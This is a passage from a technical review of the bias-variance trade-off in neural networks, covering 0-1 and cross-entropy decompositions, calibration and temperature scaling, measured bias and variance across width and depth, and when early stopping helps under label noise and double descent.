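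Some such drawback is unavoidable with 0-1 loss. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a decomposition "clean" if the bias is the loss between the best answer and some central prediction, and the variance does not depend on the labels. Suppose 70 per cent of networks answer "cat" and 30 per cent answer "dog". The error is 0.3 if the animal is a cat and 0.7 if it is a dog. With "cat" as the central prediction, the variance would have to be 0.3 for the cat and −0.3 for the dog; with "dog", it would have to be −0.7 and 0.7. The variance depends on the label either way, so 0-1 loss has no clean decomposition. Heskes also proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences and versions of them with transformed variables have a clean decomposition. Squared error belongs to this family, and so, in effect, does cross-entropy.

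### Which side of one half

Many classifiers estimate a probability for each class before choosing one. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, works with the ordinary bias and variance of that estimate. Let f be the true probability of class 1 at an input and f̂ a trained model's estimate of it. The model answers 1 if f̂ is at least ½, so its error rate is

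min(f, 1 − f) + |2f − 1| × P(f̂ is on the wrong side of ½)

The first term is the unavoidable error. If f̂ is roughly normally distributed over training sets, the last factor depends only on which side of ½ its mean lies and on how many standard deviations away. For f = 0.9, the error rates are:

| Standard deviation of f̂ | Mean of f̂ is 0.6 | Mean of f̂ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
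| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A mean of 0.6 is a poor estimate of a probability of 0.9, and the squared bias is 0.09 in every row, but the error rate still approaches its minimum of 0.10 as variance falls. With a mean of 0.4, lower variance just makes the model predict the wrong class more often.

Friedman concludes that classification often calls for much heavier smoothing than probability estimation does. Smoothing tends to pull estimates towards the overall share of class 1. If both classes are equally common, that share is ½, the same as the classification threshold, so the pull alone does not move the mean estimate across it. But pulling every estimate towards ½ by the same factor changes no answers, because it shrinks the standard deviation and the mean's distance from ½ equally. Where the mean is on the correct side of ½, under-fitting reduces the error rate only if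 the standard deviation shrinks by a larger factor than that distance does.

Averaging over more neighbours can improve classification even when it makes the probability estimates worse. In one of Friedman's simulations, each example had 20 inputs, but only one determined its class. With 12,800 training examples, the best number of neighbours was 17 for estimating the probability and 7,953 for classification, where the error rate was 1.3 per cent. When one class was three times as common as the other, heavy smoothing pulled many estimates across ½, so the best number of neighbours for classification fell to 9, with an error rate of 10.5 per cent. Raising the threshold from ½ to ¾ reduced the error rate to 1.6 per cent, with 4,400 neighbours.

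Friedman designed this task to make nearest neighbours estimate probabilities badly. On 30 standard datasets, Domingos found little support for heavy smoothing. As the number of neighbours rose from 1 to 21, average bias rose by 4.9 percentage points while variance fell by only 0.8. A single neighbour was best on 13 datasets and 21 neighbours on 11. These results are a weak test of smoothing over thousands of neighbours, and Domingos assumed that the labels had no noise, which can distort the estimates of bias. Results for decision trees were similarly mixed, with an intermediate depth limit best on 10 datasets and unlimited depth best on 14.

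Friedman's analysis explains why a biased estimate can still classify well, but it covers only two classes and relies on the normal approximation. It also does not define bias and variance for the 0-1 loss itself.

### An exact decomposition for cross-entropy

The cross-entropy loss on one example is −log q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the correct class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 4.6 when q is 0.01.

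Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof of the decomposition for all Bregman divergences. For a convex function F, the Bregman divergence between x and y is the height of F at x above the tangent to F at y. Choosing F(x) = x² gives squared error. Pfau first posted the proof in 2013 and credits earlier work with essentially the same result, including a decomposition by Hansen and Heskes from 2000.

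For cross-entropy we can derive the sum directly. Let pᵢ be the true probability of class i at some input, and qᵢ the probability from a network trained on a random training set. Define the average prediction as

q̄ᵢ = exp(E[log qᵢ]) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(E[log qᵢ]) over all classes. This is the geometric mean of the networks' predictions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives E[log qᵢ] = log q̄ᵢ + log Z, and therefore

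E[−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ] = −Σ pᵢ log q̄ᵢ − log Z = H(p) + KL(p‖q̄) − log Z

The label noise, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is the loss that remains even if the network predicts the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is the extra loss from predicting q when the true probabilities are p. KL(p‖q̄) replaces squared bias, and the remaining term, −log Z, is the variance. It equals E[KL(q̄‖q)], the expected divergence between the average prediction and a single network's prediction, because log q̄ᵢ − E[log qᵢ] is −log Z for every class. Yang and colleagues used this decomposition in some of their measurements on image classifiers.

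Suppose there are two classes, the correct one is certain, and training is equally likely to produce either of two networks. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67 for the correct class and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22 for the incorrect class. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 0.894, gives an average prediction of 0.75 for the correct class. The variance is −log Z ≈ 0.11. The table shows two more pairs of networks.

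| Probabilities given to the correct class | Average prediction | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 3.45 |

Ensembles can remove this variance. According to *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022), averaging the log-probabilities of several models gives a loss equal to their average loss minus the variance term. For the networks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this reduces the loss from an average of 0.40 to 0.29. Averaging the probabilities instead would give a probability of 0.70 and a loss of 0.36.

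### Over-confidence can be bias or variance

In each of the last two rows of the table, one network is right and the other is wrong, so the accuracy is the same in both rows. The networks in the bottom row are more confident, which raises the variance from 0.51 to 2.76 without changing the bias. If longer training turned the first pair into the second, the whole reduction in expected loss from stopping early would come from lower variance, and accuracy would not change.

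Over-confidence can also be pure bias. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.8 and every network predicts 0.99. The variance is zero, since the networks agree, and the bias is KL(p‖q̄) ≈ 0.43. Stopping training when the networks predict 0.8 would remove that bias. A rise in test cross-entropy late in training therefore does not by itself show that variance is rising. To show that, we need to compare networks trained on different samples.

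### Test loss can rise while accuracy improves

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed such a rise in a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, by a factor of ten, and both test cross-entropy and test error dropped immediately. Cross-entropy then rose as training continued, while test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident.

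Cross-entropy loss can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.8, and gives the correct class 0.15 on the other 29. Its average loss is 0.71. After more training, it classifies 73 images correctly, with a probability of 0.98, but gives the correct class only 0.005 on the other 27. The average loss has doubled to 1.45, although the network makes two fewer mistakes.

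A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues also varied the weight decay, which works much like a ridge penalty. Calibration kept improving as they increased the weight decay well beyond the value that gave the best accuracy, so the best amount of under-fitting was larger for calibration than for accuracy.

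"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that temperature scaling, a simple correction after training, often works well. It divides the logits, the raw scores from which the network computes probabilities, by a single number chosen to minimise the loss on a validation set. This changes the network's confidence but not its choice of class.

Large models trained in a single pass through their data are now often well calibrated, but miscalibration persists when training takes several passes, and fine-tuning can bring it back. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, analyse it by splitting the expected cross-entropy into two parts. Refinement error is the lowest loss that any remapping of the network's predicted probabilities could achieve. Calibration error is the rest of the loss, which the best remapping would remove. Bias and variance can each contribute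 to both parts, so this split differs from the bias-variance decomposition.

When they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 categories, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs. Stopping at the lowest validation loss was a compromise that minimised neither. They suggest fitting a temperature after every epoch and choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. In this run, that epoch came later than the ordinary minimum. They tested the rule with two types of network on three image datasets, training each combination ten times. It generally gave a lower test loss than stopping at the ordinary minimum and scaling afterwards. On tables of mixed data, the rule helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were noisier. Stopping at the best validation accuracy often gave a poor test loss on these tables,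 even after scaling.

Berta and colleagues analyse a linear classifier for two classes whose points are normally distributed with the same covariance. The direction of the weights determines the error rate and the refinement error, while their length determines the classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling multiplies the weights by a constant, and the right constant removes all the calibration error without changing their direction. If early stopping helps only by keeping the weights short, temperature scaling after full training can provide the same benefit. Early stopping is still useful if further training would worsen the direction of the weights.

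They then apply this model to logistic regression, with a ridge penalty in place of a stopping time. In an example with half as many features as training examples and a lowest possible error rate of 10 per cent, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling lowers the cross-entropy by 2 per cent, and in other cases by up to 25 per cent. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) similarly found that choosing the penalty by classification error and then applying temperature scaling gave the best test error and good calibration.

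The penalty that minimises refinement error can be weaker or stronger than the one that minimises calibration error, depending on the features. When most features are about equally informative, refinement error is lowest at a weaker penalty than calibration error, so choosing the penalty by loss tends to under-fit too much. When a few informative features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error is lowest at a stronger penalty than calibration error. Choosing by loss then fits the classifier too closely, and it is better to under-fit more and correct the confidence afterwards.

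## Direct measurements of bias and variance in networks

We can measure the test error of a single trained network, but not its bias or variance, because both depend on what the same training procedure would produce from other training samples. Researchers therefore train many copies of a network on different training sets and compare their predictions. They have done this for networks of different widths and depths and, less often, for different training times. The results fit the classical explanation fairly well for training time but poorly for width.

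### Estimating an average over training sets

Suppose three networks, each trained on a different sample, predict 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for an input whose true value is 1. The average prediction is 0.7, so the measured squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The squared distances from the average are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, and their mean, 0.027, is the measured variance. The squared bias and variance add up to 0.117, the average squared error of the three networks.

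Both measurements are slightly wrong because they use the average of a limited number of networks in place of the true average over all possible training sets. The average of M networks has 1/M of the variance of a single network, which inflates the measured squared bias by that amount. The measured variance is too low by the same amount, unless researchers divide by M − 1 instead of M. The error is 2 per cent of the variance with 50 networks and 10 per cent with 10.

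The choice of training sets causes larger errors. With artificial data, researchers can generate a fresh sample for every network, but with real data they usually have to reuse one pool of examples. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, made 50 bootstrap copies of each training set. A bootstrap copy is made by drawing examples at random from the original set until the copy is the same size, and the same example can be drawn more than once. A typical copy therefore lacks about 37 per cent of the original examples and repeats some of the others.

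All the bootstrap copies come from the same original sample, so anything unusual about that sample affects every network in the same way. For example, the average of n measurements has no bias and a variance of σ²/n. Bootstrap copies would give roughly the right variance, but they would also show a squared bias of about σ²/n because they all share the original sample's error.

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two random halves and training a network on each. Because the halves share no images, half the squared difference between the two predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Subtracting it from the total error gives the squared bias. The disadvantage is that each network is trained on only 25,000 images. Splitting the data into more parts would provide more networks but leave less data for each. Yang and colleagues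 repeated the random split three times, which gave them six networks for each width. As a check, they compared estimates from two separate parts of the data, which differed by only 0.6 per cent for bias and 3 per cent for variance. Their estimates for cross-entropy were less reliable, overstating bias and understating variance.

Another error comes from not knowing the true average label. Both studies used the test labels in its place, which adds the label noise to the measured squared bias. The added amount is the same for every network, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them, but it exaggerates the share of the error due to bias.

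Experiments that add noise only to the training labels have a related problem, because even a network that learned the noisy label probabilities perfectly would show bias when tested on clean labels. If 20 per cent of the labels are random picks from ten classes, the correct class keeps 82 per cent of the labels and each of the others gets 2 per cent, so the squared bias would be 0.18² + 9 × 0.02² = 0.036.

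### The first measurements, on small networks

Geman and colleagues used two tasks in their 1992 experiments. In the first, the inputs were points in a rectangle, which a wavy line divided into two classes. In the "deterministic" version, a point's position determined its class. In the "ambiguous" version, the label was the class of a random spot within a distance of 1 from the point, so points near the line could have either label. Geman and colleagues had designed the task, so they knew the true average label at every point. They trained networks with 1 to 15 hidden units on 100 training sets of 100 examples each, for 3,000 steps of gradient descent.

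The network with 15 hidden units did best on the deterministic task, but the one with a single hidden unit did best on the ambiguous task. A one-unit network's output depends only on the distance from a straight line, so it can't follow the waves, but its low variance outweighed the resulting bias. With five units, squared bias on the ambiguous task was about 0.05 and variance about 0.13. Nearest-neighbour predictors showed the same pattern, doing best with two or three neighbours on the deterministic task and eight or nine on the ambiguous one.

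These results agree with the classical prediction that a looser fit works better when labels are noisier. However, the largest network had only 61 weights for 100 examples, so the experiment did not test over-parameterised networks.

The second task was recognising handwritten digits. Geman and colleagues had 1,200 digits from 12 people, each digit a grid of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. To make the task harder, they flipped each pixel with 20 per cent probability. The noise was in the inputs, and they used the labels as the true averages because most digits were still recognisable. They kept 600 digits for testing and drew 50 training sets of 200 from the rest, so any two sets had about a third of their digits in common. For a plain average, this much overlap would cause a third of the variance to be counted as bias.

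A network with four hidden units had its lowest total error after about 100 steps, while its training error was still falling. Squared bias fell and variance rose steadily throughout training, as the bias-variance explanation predicts. The overlap between training sets probably did not create this pattern, since it would tend to make a rise in variance look smaller.

### The dip in variance

Geman and colleagues also compared networks with up to 24 hidden units on the digits. For each size, they used the stopping time that gave the lowest total error. They concluded that bias falls and variance rises as the number of hidden units grows, but their measured variance dipped for the largest networks. They suggested that convergence problems, and perhaps their decision to stop training early, had obscured the trend.

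Neal rejects this explanation, pointing out that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of their graph. It also falls between about 7 and 15 hidden units on the deterministic version of the first task. In Neal's view, these experiments did not support the claim that variance rises with width.

Neal is right that the measured variance does not keep rising, but the digit experiment cannot isolate the effect of width. Each network size had its own stopping time, so the variance may have fallen because of the extra units or because of when training stopped. The result for 24 units also came from 10 training sets instead of 50, which makes its measured variance about 8 per cent lower than 50 sets would give, too small an error to explain a fall over most of the graph.

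Another possible explanation is the number of weights. Each training set has 2,000 target values, ten for each of the 200 digits. By a simple count, a network has more weights than target values once it has eight hidden units, which is roughly where the fall begins. This may be a coincidence, but later experiments found the same kind of fall in much larger networks.

### Wider networks with lower variance

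Neal and colleagues knew of no published measurements of this kind on neural networks since 1992. They trained networks with one hidden layer on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They trained 50 networks of each width, one on each bootstrap copy. They used no weight decay or other deliberate regularisation, and they generally continued training long after the networks had classified every training example correctly. Bias and variance both fell as the networks became wider.

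They then reduced the MNIST training set to 100 examples and trained for 10,000 epochs. Bias and variance still both fell as width increased, although the classical explanation implies that wide networks should have particularly high variance with so little data. They also trained 100 networks of each width on 80 noisy points from a sine wave. The curves learned by networks with 10,000 hidden units were much more alike than those learned by networks with 15.

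The result on 100 examples depended on the step size, which Neal and colleagues tuned separately for each width using a validation set. When they used the same step size for every width, bias no longer fell steadily and a U-shaped curve appeared. They argue that a fixed step size suits some widths better than others. Tuning is the right way to find out how well each width can perform, and practitioners would do it too, but it means that the evidence on small datasets applies to wide networks with a well-chosen step size, not to width alone. Variance also fell with width when every step used the whole training set, so random batches did not cause the decrease.

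To find out why variance fell, they trained 100 networks of each width, using 10 random starts on each of 10 training sets. They divided the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance due to sampling + variance due to optimisation

The variance due to sampling is the variance across training sets after each set's predictions are averaged over random starts. The variance due to optimisation is the average variance between networks trained on the same set from different random starts. Once the networks were over-parameterised, the variance due to optimisation fell with width, while the variance due to sampling rose slowly and then levelled off. Total variance therefore fell because networks with different random starts made more similar predictions, not because they became less sensitive to the training data.

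Averaging networks with different random initialisations reduces only the variance due to optimisation. In a very wide network, most of the remaining variance comes from the sampling of the training data, so early stopping may still reduce it.

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the variance differently. It measures the variance over training sets with the starting weights fixed, and the variance over starting weights with the training set fixed. These generally do not add up to the total variance. In the earlier example of a prediction a × b, both are 1, and so is the total. Neal and colleagues' sampling variance would be 0 in that example, because it leaves out any effect of the data that disappears when predictions are averaged over starting weights.

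### A variance that rises and then falls

Yang and colleagues varied the width of ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier, from 2 to 64 by changing the number of filters in each layer. The standard network has a width of 16. They trained on squared error for 500 epochs with weight decay. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. The same pattern appeared in other convolutional networks, on CIFAR-100, and in networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and on pictures of clothing.

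This helps reconcile the earlier experiments. Experiments on small networks may show the classical trade-off because variance is still rising, while those on large networks show bias and variance falling together. Yang and colleagues point out that the rise and fall in variance also appears in the graphs of Neal and co-authors.

The shape of the total error depends on how large the variance is. With clean labels and squared error, variance was small compared with bias, so total error kept falling as width increased. When Yang and colleagues replaced 10 or 20 per cent of the labels with random ones, variance increased enough to produce double descent. With cross-entropy and 10,000 training images, variance dominated, and the expected loss rose and then fell.

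Using a smaller network is therefore a poor way to reduce error on clean images. Below the variance peak, narrowing the network increases bias by more than it reduces variance. Above the peak, narrowing it increases both. Shrinking the network can help near the peak if the labels are noisy or the loss is cross-entropy, but making it wider can also help there.

Yang and colleagues suspect that regularisation causes variance to fall in the widest networks. It may contribute, but Neal and co-authors found that variance fell even without weight decay. Weight decay does appear to reduce variance at a given width. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet34 on 10,000 images, variance was lower with a weight decay of 0.0005 than with 0.0001. This result supports the classical account of penalties, although it compares only two settings on a single random split.

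#### Depth and altered images

Depth fits the classical trade-off better than width does. Yang and colleagues compared networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that greater depth generally lowered bias and raised variance. Variance changed by only about 0.01, less than bias did, so deeper networks usually had lower total error.

Neal and colleagues found the same directions of change in networks with up to 200 layers. They had to choose the starting weights carefully to keep signals from growing or shrinking across layers. With this precaution, variance rose slowly with depth, and test error rose by only about 0.1 per cent between 25 and 200 layers. Without it, variance rose much faster and bias did not fall steadily, so some of the apparent harm from depth was due to difficulties in training. A shallower network has lower variance, but the reduction is usually too small to justify the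 added bias.

Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR10-C, a version of the test images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and simulated weather. Bias and variance both increased, but most of the extra error came from bias. Reducing variance would therefore do little to close the gap between ordinary and corrupted images. Deeper networks had lower error on the corrupted images because their bias fell by more than their variance rose.

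### Changing the training time instead of the size

If longer training affected variance the way greater width does, variance would rise and then fall during training. Heckel and Yilmaz tested this with a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of the training labels randomised. They trained the network until it fitted the training set, estimating bias and variance with the method of Yang and co-authors.

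Variance kept rising as training continued, while bias fell, rose and fell again. (The figure's caption and the main text both describe the result this way, but one sentence in the appendix swaps the two descriptions.) Making a network larger can eventually lower its variance, but training for longer did not do so here.

The test error of this network also fell, rose and fell again. The second fall must have come from a drop in bias, since variance was still increasing. While bias and variance were both rising, stopping earlier would have reduced both, so the benefit of stopping early did not come entirely from trading one for the other. Bias and variance could also rise together if the network lost useful features while memorising noise, as in Montanari and Urbani's theory, but Heckel and Yilmaz did not test this explanation. Their result is for one network at one noise level. In Geman and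 colleagues' digit experiment, by contrast, bias fell throughout training.

Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, also found that bias reached a minimum and then rose when networks trained on noisy data. However, as in their later proton study, all the networks trained on the same noisy measurements, and the usual definition of variance would include the effect of that noise. Shared noise is less likely to explain Heckel and Yilmaz's result, because they used a method that compares networks trained on separate samples.

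Simulations can avoid this problem by generating new data for every run. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) averages over 100,000 training sets, far more than would be feasible with deep networks. At first, test error falls as the model learns the strongest directions in the data. Variance accumulates more slowly and eventually becomes the larger part of the error, so test error reaches a minimum and then rises. This closely matches the classical account of early stopping, but the model's features stay fixed, so these simulations cannot show how learning new features would affect bias.

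### Easy and hard examples

Averages over a test set can hide large differences between examples. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, measured bias and variance separately for each test image. In one experiment, they trained 20 copies of a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using different starting weights and bootstrap samples. For images the networks classified correctly, squared bias and variance were approximately equal.

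The networks disagreed most about the images on which their average prediction was least accurate. If they gave the correct class a probability of 0.99 on average, their predictions typically differed from that average by about 0.01, compared with about 0.10 if the average was 0.90. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of squared bias and variance in four combinations of network and dataset, and it accounted for at least 97.7 per cent of the variation in each. The pattern was stronger in larger networks and absent in the smallest ones.

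This result is compatible with the bias-variance trade-off, despite the paper's title. The trade-off describes how bias and variance change on the same examples as the fit becomes looser, whereas Chen and colleagues compare different examples under the same fit. A hard image can have more bias and more variance than an easy one, even if stopping training earlier would raise the bias and lower the variance on both. Some connection between bias and variance is also unavoidable because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so networks whose average probability is very close to 1 cannot disagree much.

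The measurements suggest a limit on how much under-fitting can help by reducing variance. For misclassified images, squared bias was larger than variance. If the two are about equal on the other images, variance makes up at most about half of the total squared error, so removing all of it without adding bias would reduce the error by at most about half. The limit may be somewhat higher as a share of the avoidable error, because Chen and colleagues used test labels in place of the true averages and so counted label noise as bias.

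### Stopping early or using a smaller network

The effect of a looser fit on bias and variance depends on how the trainer achieves it.

| Change | Squared bias | Variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier, noisy digits | Higher | Lower | Geman and colleagues |
| Stop earlier, noisy labels | Higher or lower, depending on the epoch | Lower | Heckel and Yilmaz |
| Narrower network, below the variance peak | Higher | Lower | Yang and colleagues |
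| Narrower network, above the variance peak | Higher | Higher | Yang and colleagues |
| Shallower network | Usually higher | Lower | Neal and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |

Early stopping reduced variance in both experiments, as the classical explanation requires. The digit experiment supports that explanation more clearly, because bias rose as variance fell and the total error improved. The experiment with noisy labels supports early stopping as a practice, but part of the benefit may have come from lower bias. Narrowing a network that is already wider than the width at which variance peaks increases both bias and variance, so the trade-off does not justify it.

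Neal and colleagues found that variance fell with width whether or not they stopped training early. A practitioner can therefore use a wide network to reduce bias and the variance due to random initialisation, then stop early if the variance due to sampling is still large. How much early stopping helps depends on the data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with clean labels and squared error, variance was a small part of the error, so reducing it could help only a little. Random labels increased the variance, which leaves more for early stopping to reduce.

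## Training experiments: does stopping early lower test error?

Measuring variance requires training many networks, but a single training run is enough to see whether stopping early would have helped. The experimenter records test error throughout training and compares the lowest value with the final one. The results vary widely. Early stopping greatly lowers test error for networks trained to resist deliberately altered inputs, and it often helps when many training labels are wrong. However, some large image networks predict best after they have fitted every random label in the training set.

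### Reading a test-error curve

A curve of squared error shows the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, but not each part separately. Suppose test error rises from 0.20 to 0.25 late in training. Variance may have risen by 0.08 while squared bias fell by 0.03, as in the classical account. Or variance may have risen by 0.02 and squared bias by 0.03, in which case stopping early limits both increases without a trade-off. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because rising variance can cancel falling bias. Most of the experiments below report the share of wrong answers, which doesn't split into a simple sum of these parts.

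The test-error curve can also mislead about how much stopping early helps. Test error fluctuates from one epoch to the next, so the lowest of several hundred values is partly luck, and a fair test requires choosing the stopping time on a validation set. The final value also depends on how long training runs, since a network whose test error is rising at epoch 500 may have a lower error at epoch 4,000.

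### Large networks behave like small ones on the way

If a large network resembles a smaller one partway through training, stopping early can replace choosing a smaller network. *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) tested this idea on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, controlling a robot arm and steering a car from camera images. Each problem had 100 to 1,000 training examples, and the networks had 2 to 800 hidden units, with about 100,000 weights in the largest. The largest networks predicted worse than smaller ones on only three problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to establish.

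To find out why, they saved the best version of each network with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on the pronunciation task. They then trained a network with 800 units and compared its predictions with those of the saved networks after every epoch. Its predictions came closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, and so on in order of size, before moving away from them all. The squared distance between the models was about 200 to 400, while their error against the true labels, on the same scale, was about 1,600. At least on this task, a large network stopped at the right moment had learned much the same function as a smaller one.

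Small networks also overtrained considerably on the pronunciation task, so choosing a small network may not remove the need to stop training early.

Caruana and colleagues also showed that a model can overfit one part of a problem while under-fitting another. Their target curve was gentle on the left, where it had five training points, and wavy on the right, where it had 15. A polynomial of order 6 suited the left side but wasn't flexible enough for the right, while one of order 10 followed the waves better but overfitted the left. Networks with up to 100 hidden units fitted both sides well when trained by ordinary gradient descent. With conjugate gradient, an optimiser that reaches a lower training error, large networks overfitted the gentle side, so whether the extra units did harm depended on the optimiser.

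### Test error that falls twice

These experiments suggest stopping when test error starts to rise, but that rule can fail in deeper networks. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at many widths for up to 4,000 epochs. They replaced a share of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones and measured test error against the correct labels.

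With 20 per cent wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the best stopping time depended on the width of the network. The narrowest networks could never fit all the labels, and their test error fell throughout training, so stopping early made them worse. Networks of medium width could only just fit the labels by the end of training, and their test error followed the classical U shape. In wide networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. With 10 per cent wrong labels, test error could finish below its first minimum, in which case stopping at the first rise would have produced a worse network than training to the end.

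Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this number. Suppose a network trains on 50,000 images, and after 50 epochs it could have fitted only 20,000. Under their hypothesis, more training lowers test error at that point, may raise it when the number is close to 50,000, and lowers it again when the number is well above 50,000. They conclude that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range, when the network can barely fit its training set. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to set the width of this range or the tolerance for "almost perfectly", so a trainer cannot use the hypothesis to decide in advance whether to stop.

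The same paper found that test error can peak as networks grow, even without added label noise, for example on CIFAR-100. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers no longer expect that peak when training includes common practices such as early stopping. This may be why studies that scale up vision networks generally don't find one.

### Two noise thresholds

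The amount of label noise matters as much as the size of the network. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 10 per cent noisy labels, using ten random seeds for each combination of noise and width. For a network of the standard width, they found:

| Noisy labels | Course of test error | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
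| None | Falls throughout | At the end |
| 2.5 to 5% | Falls, rises and falls again | At the end |
| 10% | Falls, rises and falls again | At the first minimum |

At 2.5 per cent label noise, the rise was barely larger than the ordinary fluctuation in test error, and below that level no rise appeared at any width. In a network about one and a half times as wide, training to the end remained best up to 7.5 per cent. Early stopping therefore failed only at intermediate noise levels. It offered no benefit with clean labels, and the simple rule worked when many labels were noisy.

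These thresholds vary between experiments. With 10 per cent label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues had found that test error was in some cases lowest at the end of training, while Stephenson and Lee found it lower at the first minimum. The two teams trained similar networks on the same images, but with different optimiser settings. Both results agree with the classical account that noisier labels make early stopping more useful. They fit it less well in that test error rises and then recovers, which would be odd if longer training only exchanged bias for variance across the whole network.

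### Changing how fast each layer learns

Heckel and Yilmaz attribute the recovery to parts of the network that learn at different speeds, each with its own bias-variance trade-off, as in their regression example with two features. They tested this on two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent random label noise. For a network with four convolutional layers and one final layer, they used the starting weights to predict that the final layer would learn much faster than the others. When they reduced only that layer's step size, the double descent disappeared and the lowest test error was below that of the ordinary run. In ResNet18, they removed the double descent by reducing the step size for the later half of the layers.

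The lower error still depended on stopping at the right moment. The experiment is good evidence for the explanation based on different learning speeds, because Heckel and Yilmaz changed the speeds and got the predicted result. It doesn't prove that each layer has a classical trade-off. Their measurements on the smaller network, described in the previous section, showed bias and variance rising together for part of the run.

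Stephenson and Lee removed the double descent in nearly the opposite way. At each epoch, they replaced the partly trained network's final layer with an approximation to the weights it would reach if trained indefinitely on the current features. With noisy labels, the resulting network had a lower test error than the ordinary one, and with clean labels their test errors were equal. Slowing the final layer down and finishing its training at once both change its timing relative to the layers below.

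"Fitting more" has a limited meaning in this experiment, because the final layer of a standard ResNet18 receives 512 features, far too few to memorise 50,000 labels by itself. Training that layer to convergence is close to ordinary regression with many more examples than features, so the layer can memorise noise only if the earlier layers have already encoded the noise in their features.

In another test, they removed the fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 strongest components, which account for 90 per cent of the variation between pixels. The double descent vanished, although the network could still fit the training labels. But test error was higher, which suggests that the later fall in test error had come from learning useful detail.

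*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also finds that label noise is important, since epoch-wise double descent disappears when the noise is removed. While test accuracy was getting worse, a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal features did better than the network's own output, so the final layer was using those features poorly. But other measures suggested that the features were deteriorating too, so the final layer may not be the full explanation. If so, stopping early prevents damage to the features that retraining the final layer can't fully repair.

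### Random labels that did little harm

In all these experiments, early stopping helped once there was enough label noise. By contrast, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report experiments on image networks in which early stopping made almost no difference to test error, even though a fifth of the training labels were random. Those experiments led to their kernel theory.

The experimenters built a training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 2,800 cats labelled +1, 2,800 dogs labelled −1 and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled by a coin flip. The network could learn a rule for cats and dogs, but it had to memorise the automobiles one by one. To see what happened to the rule as the network memorised the automobiles, the experimenters tracked its error on the automobiles' assigned labels and its error on 2,000 new cats and dogs throughout training.

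The experiments compared networks with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per example (roughly 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 weights in total). The simplest kind kept its random convolutional features fixed and trained only the output layer. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Every network except the fixed-feature one was trained on squared error for 1,500 epochs, without weight decay, altered copies of the images or any reduction in step size. Each curve is an average over about 30 runs.

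The error of the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks on new cats and dogs fell, then rose as they memorised the automobiles, as the classical account predicts. The larger, deeper networks showed essentially no such rise. Their test error was lowest after they had fitted the label given to every automobile, so stopping before they had memorised this noise would have produced a worse classifier.

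#### Checking other explanations

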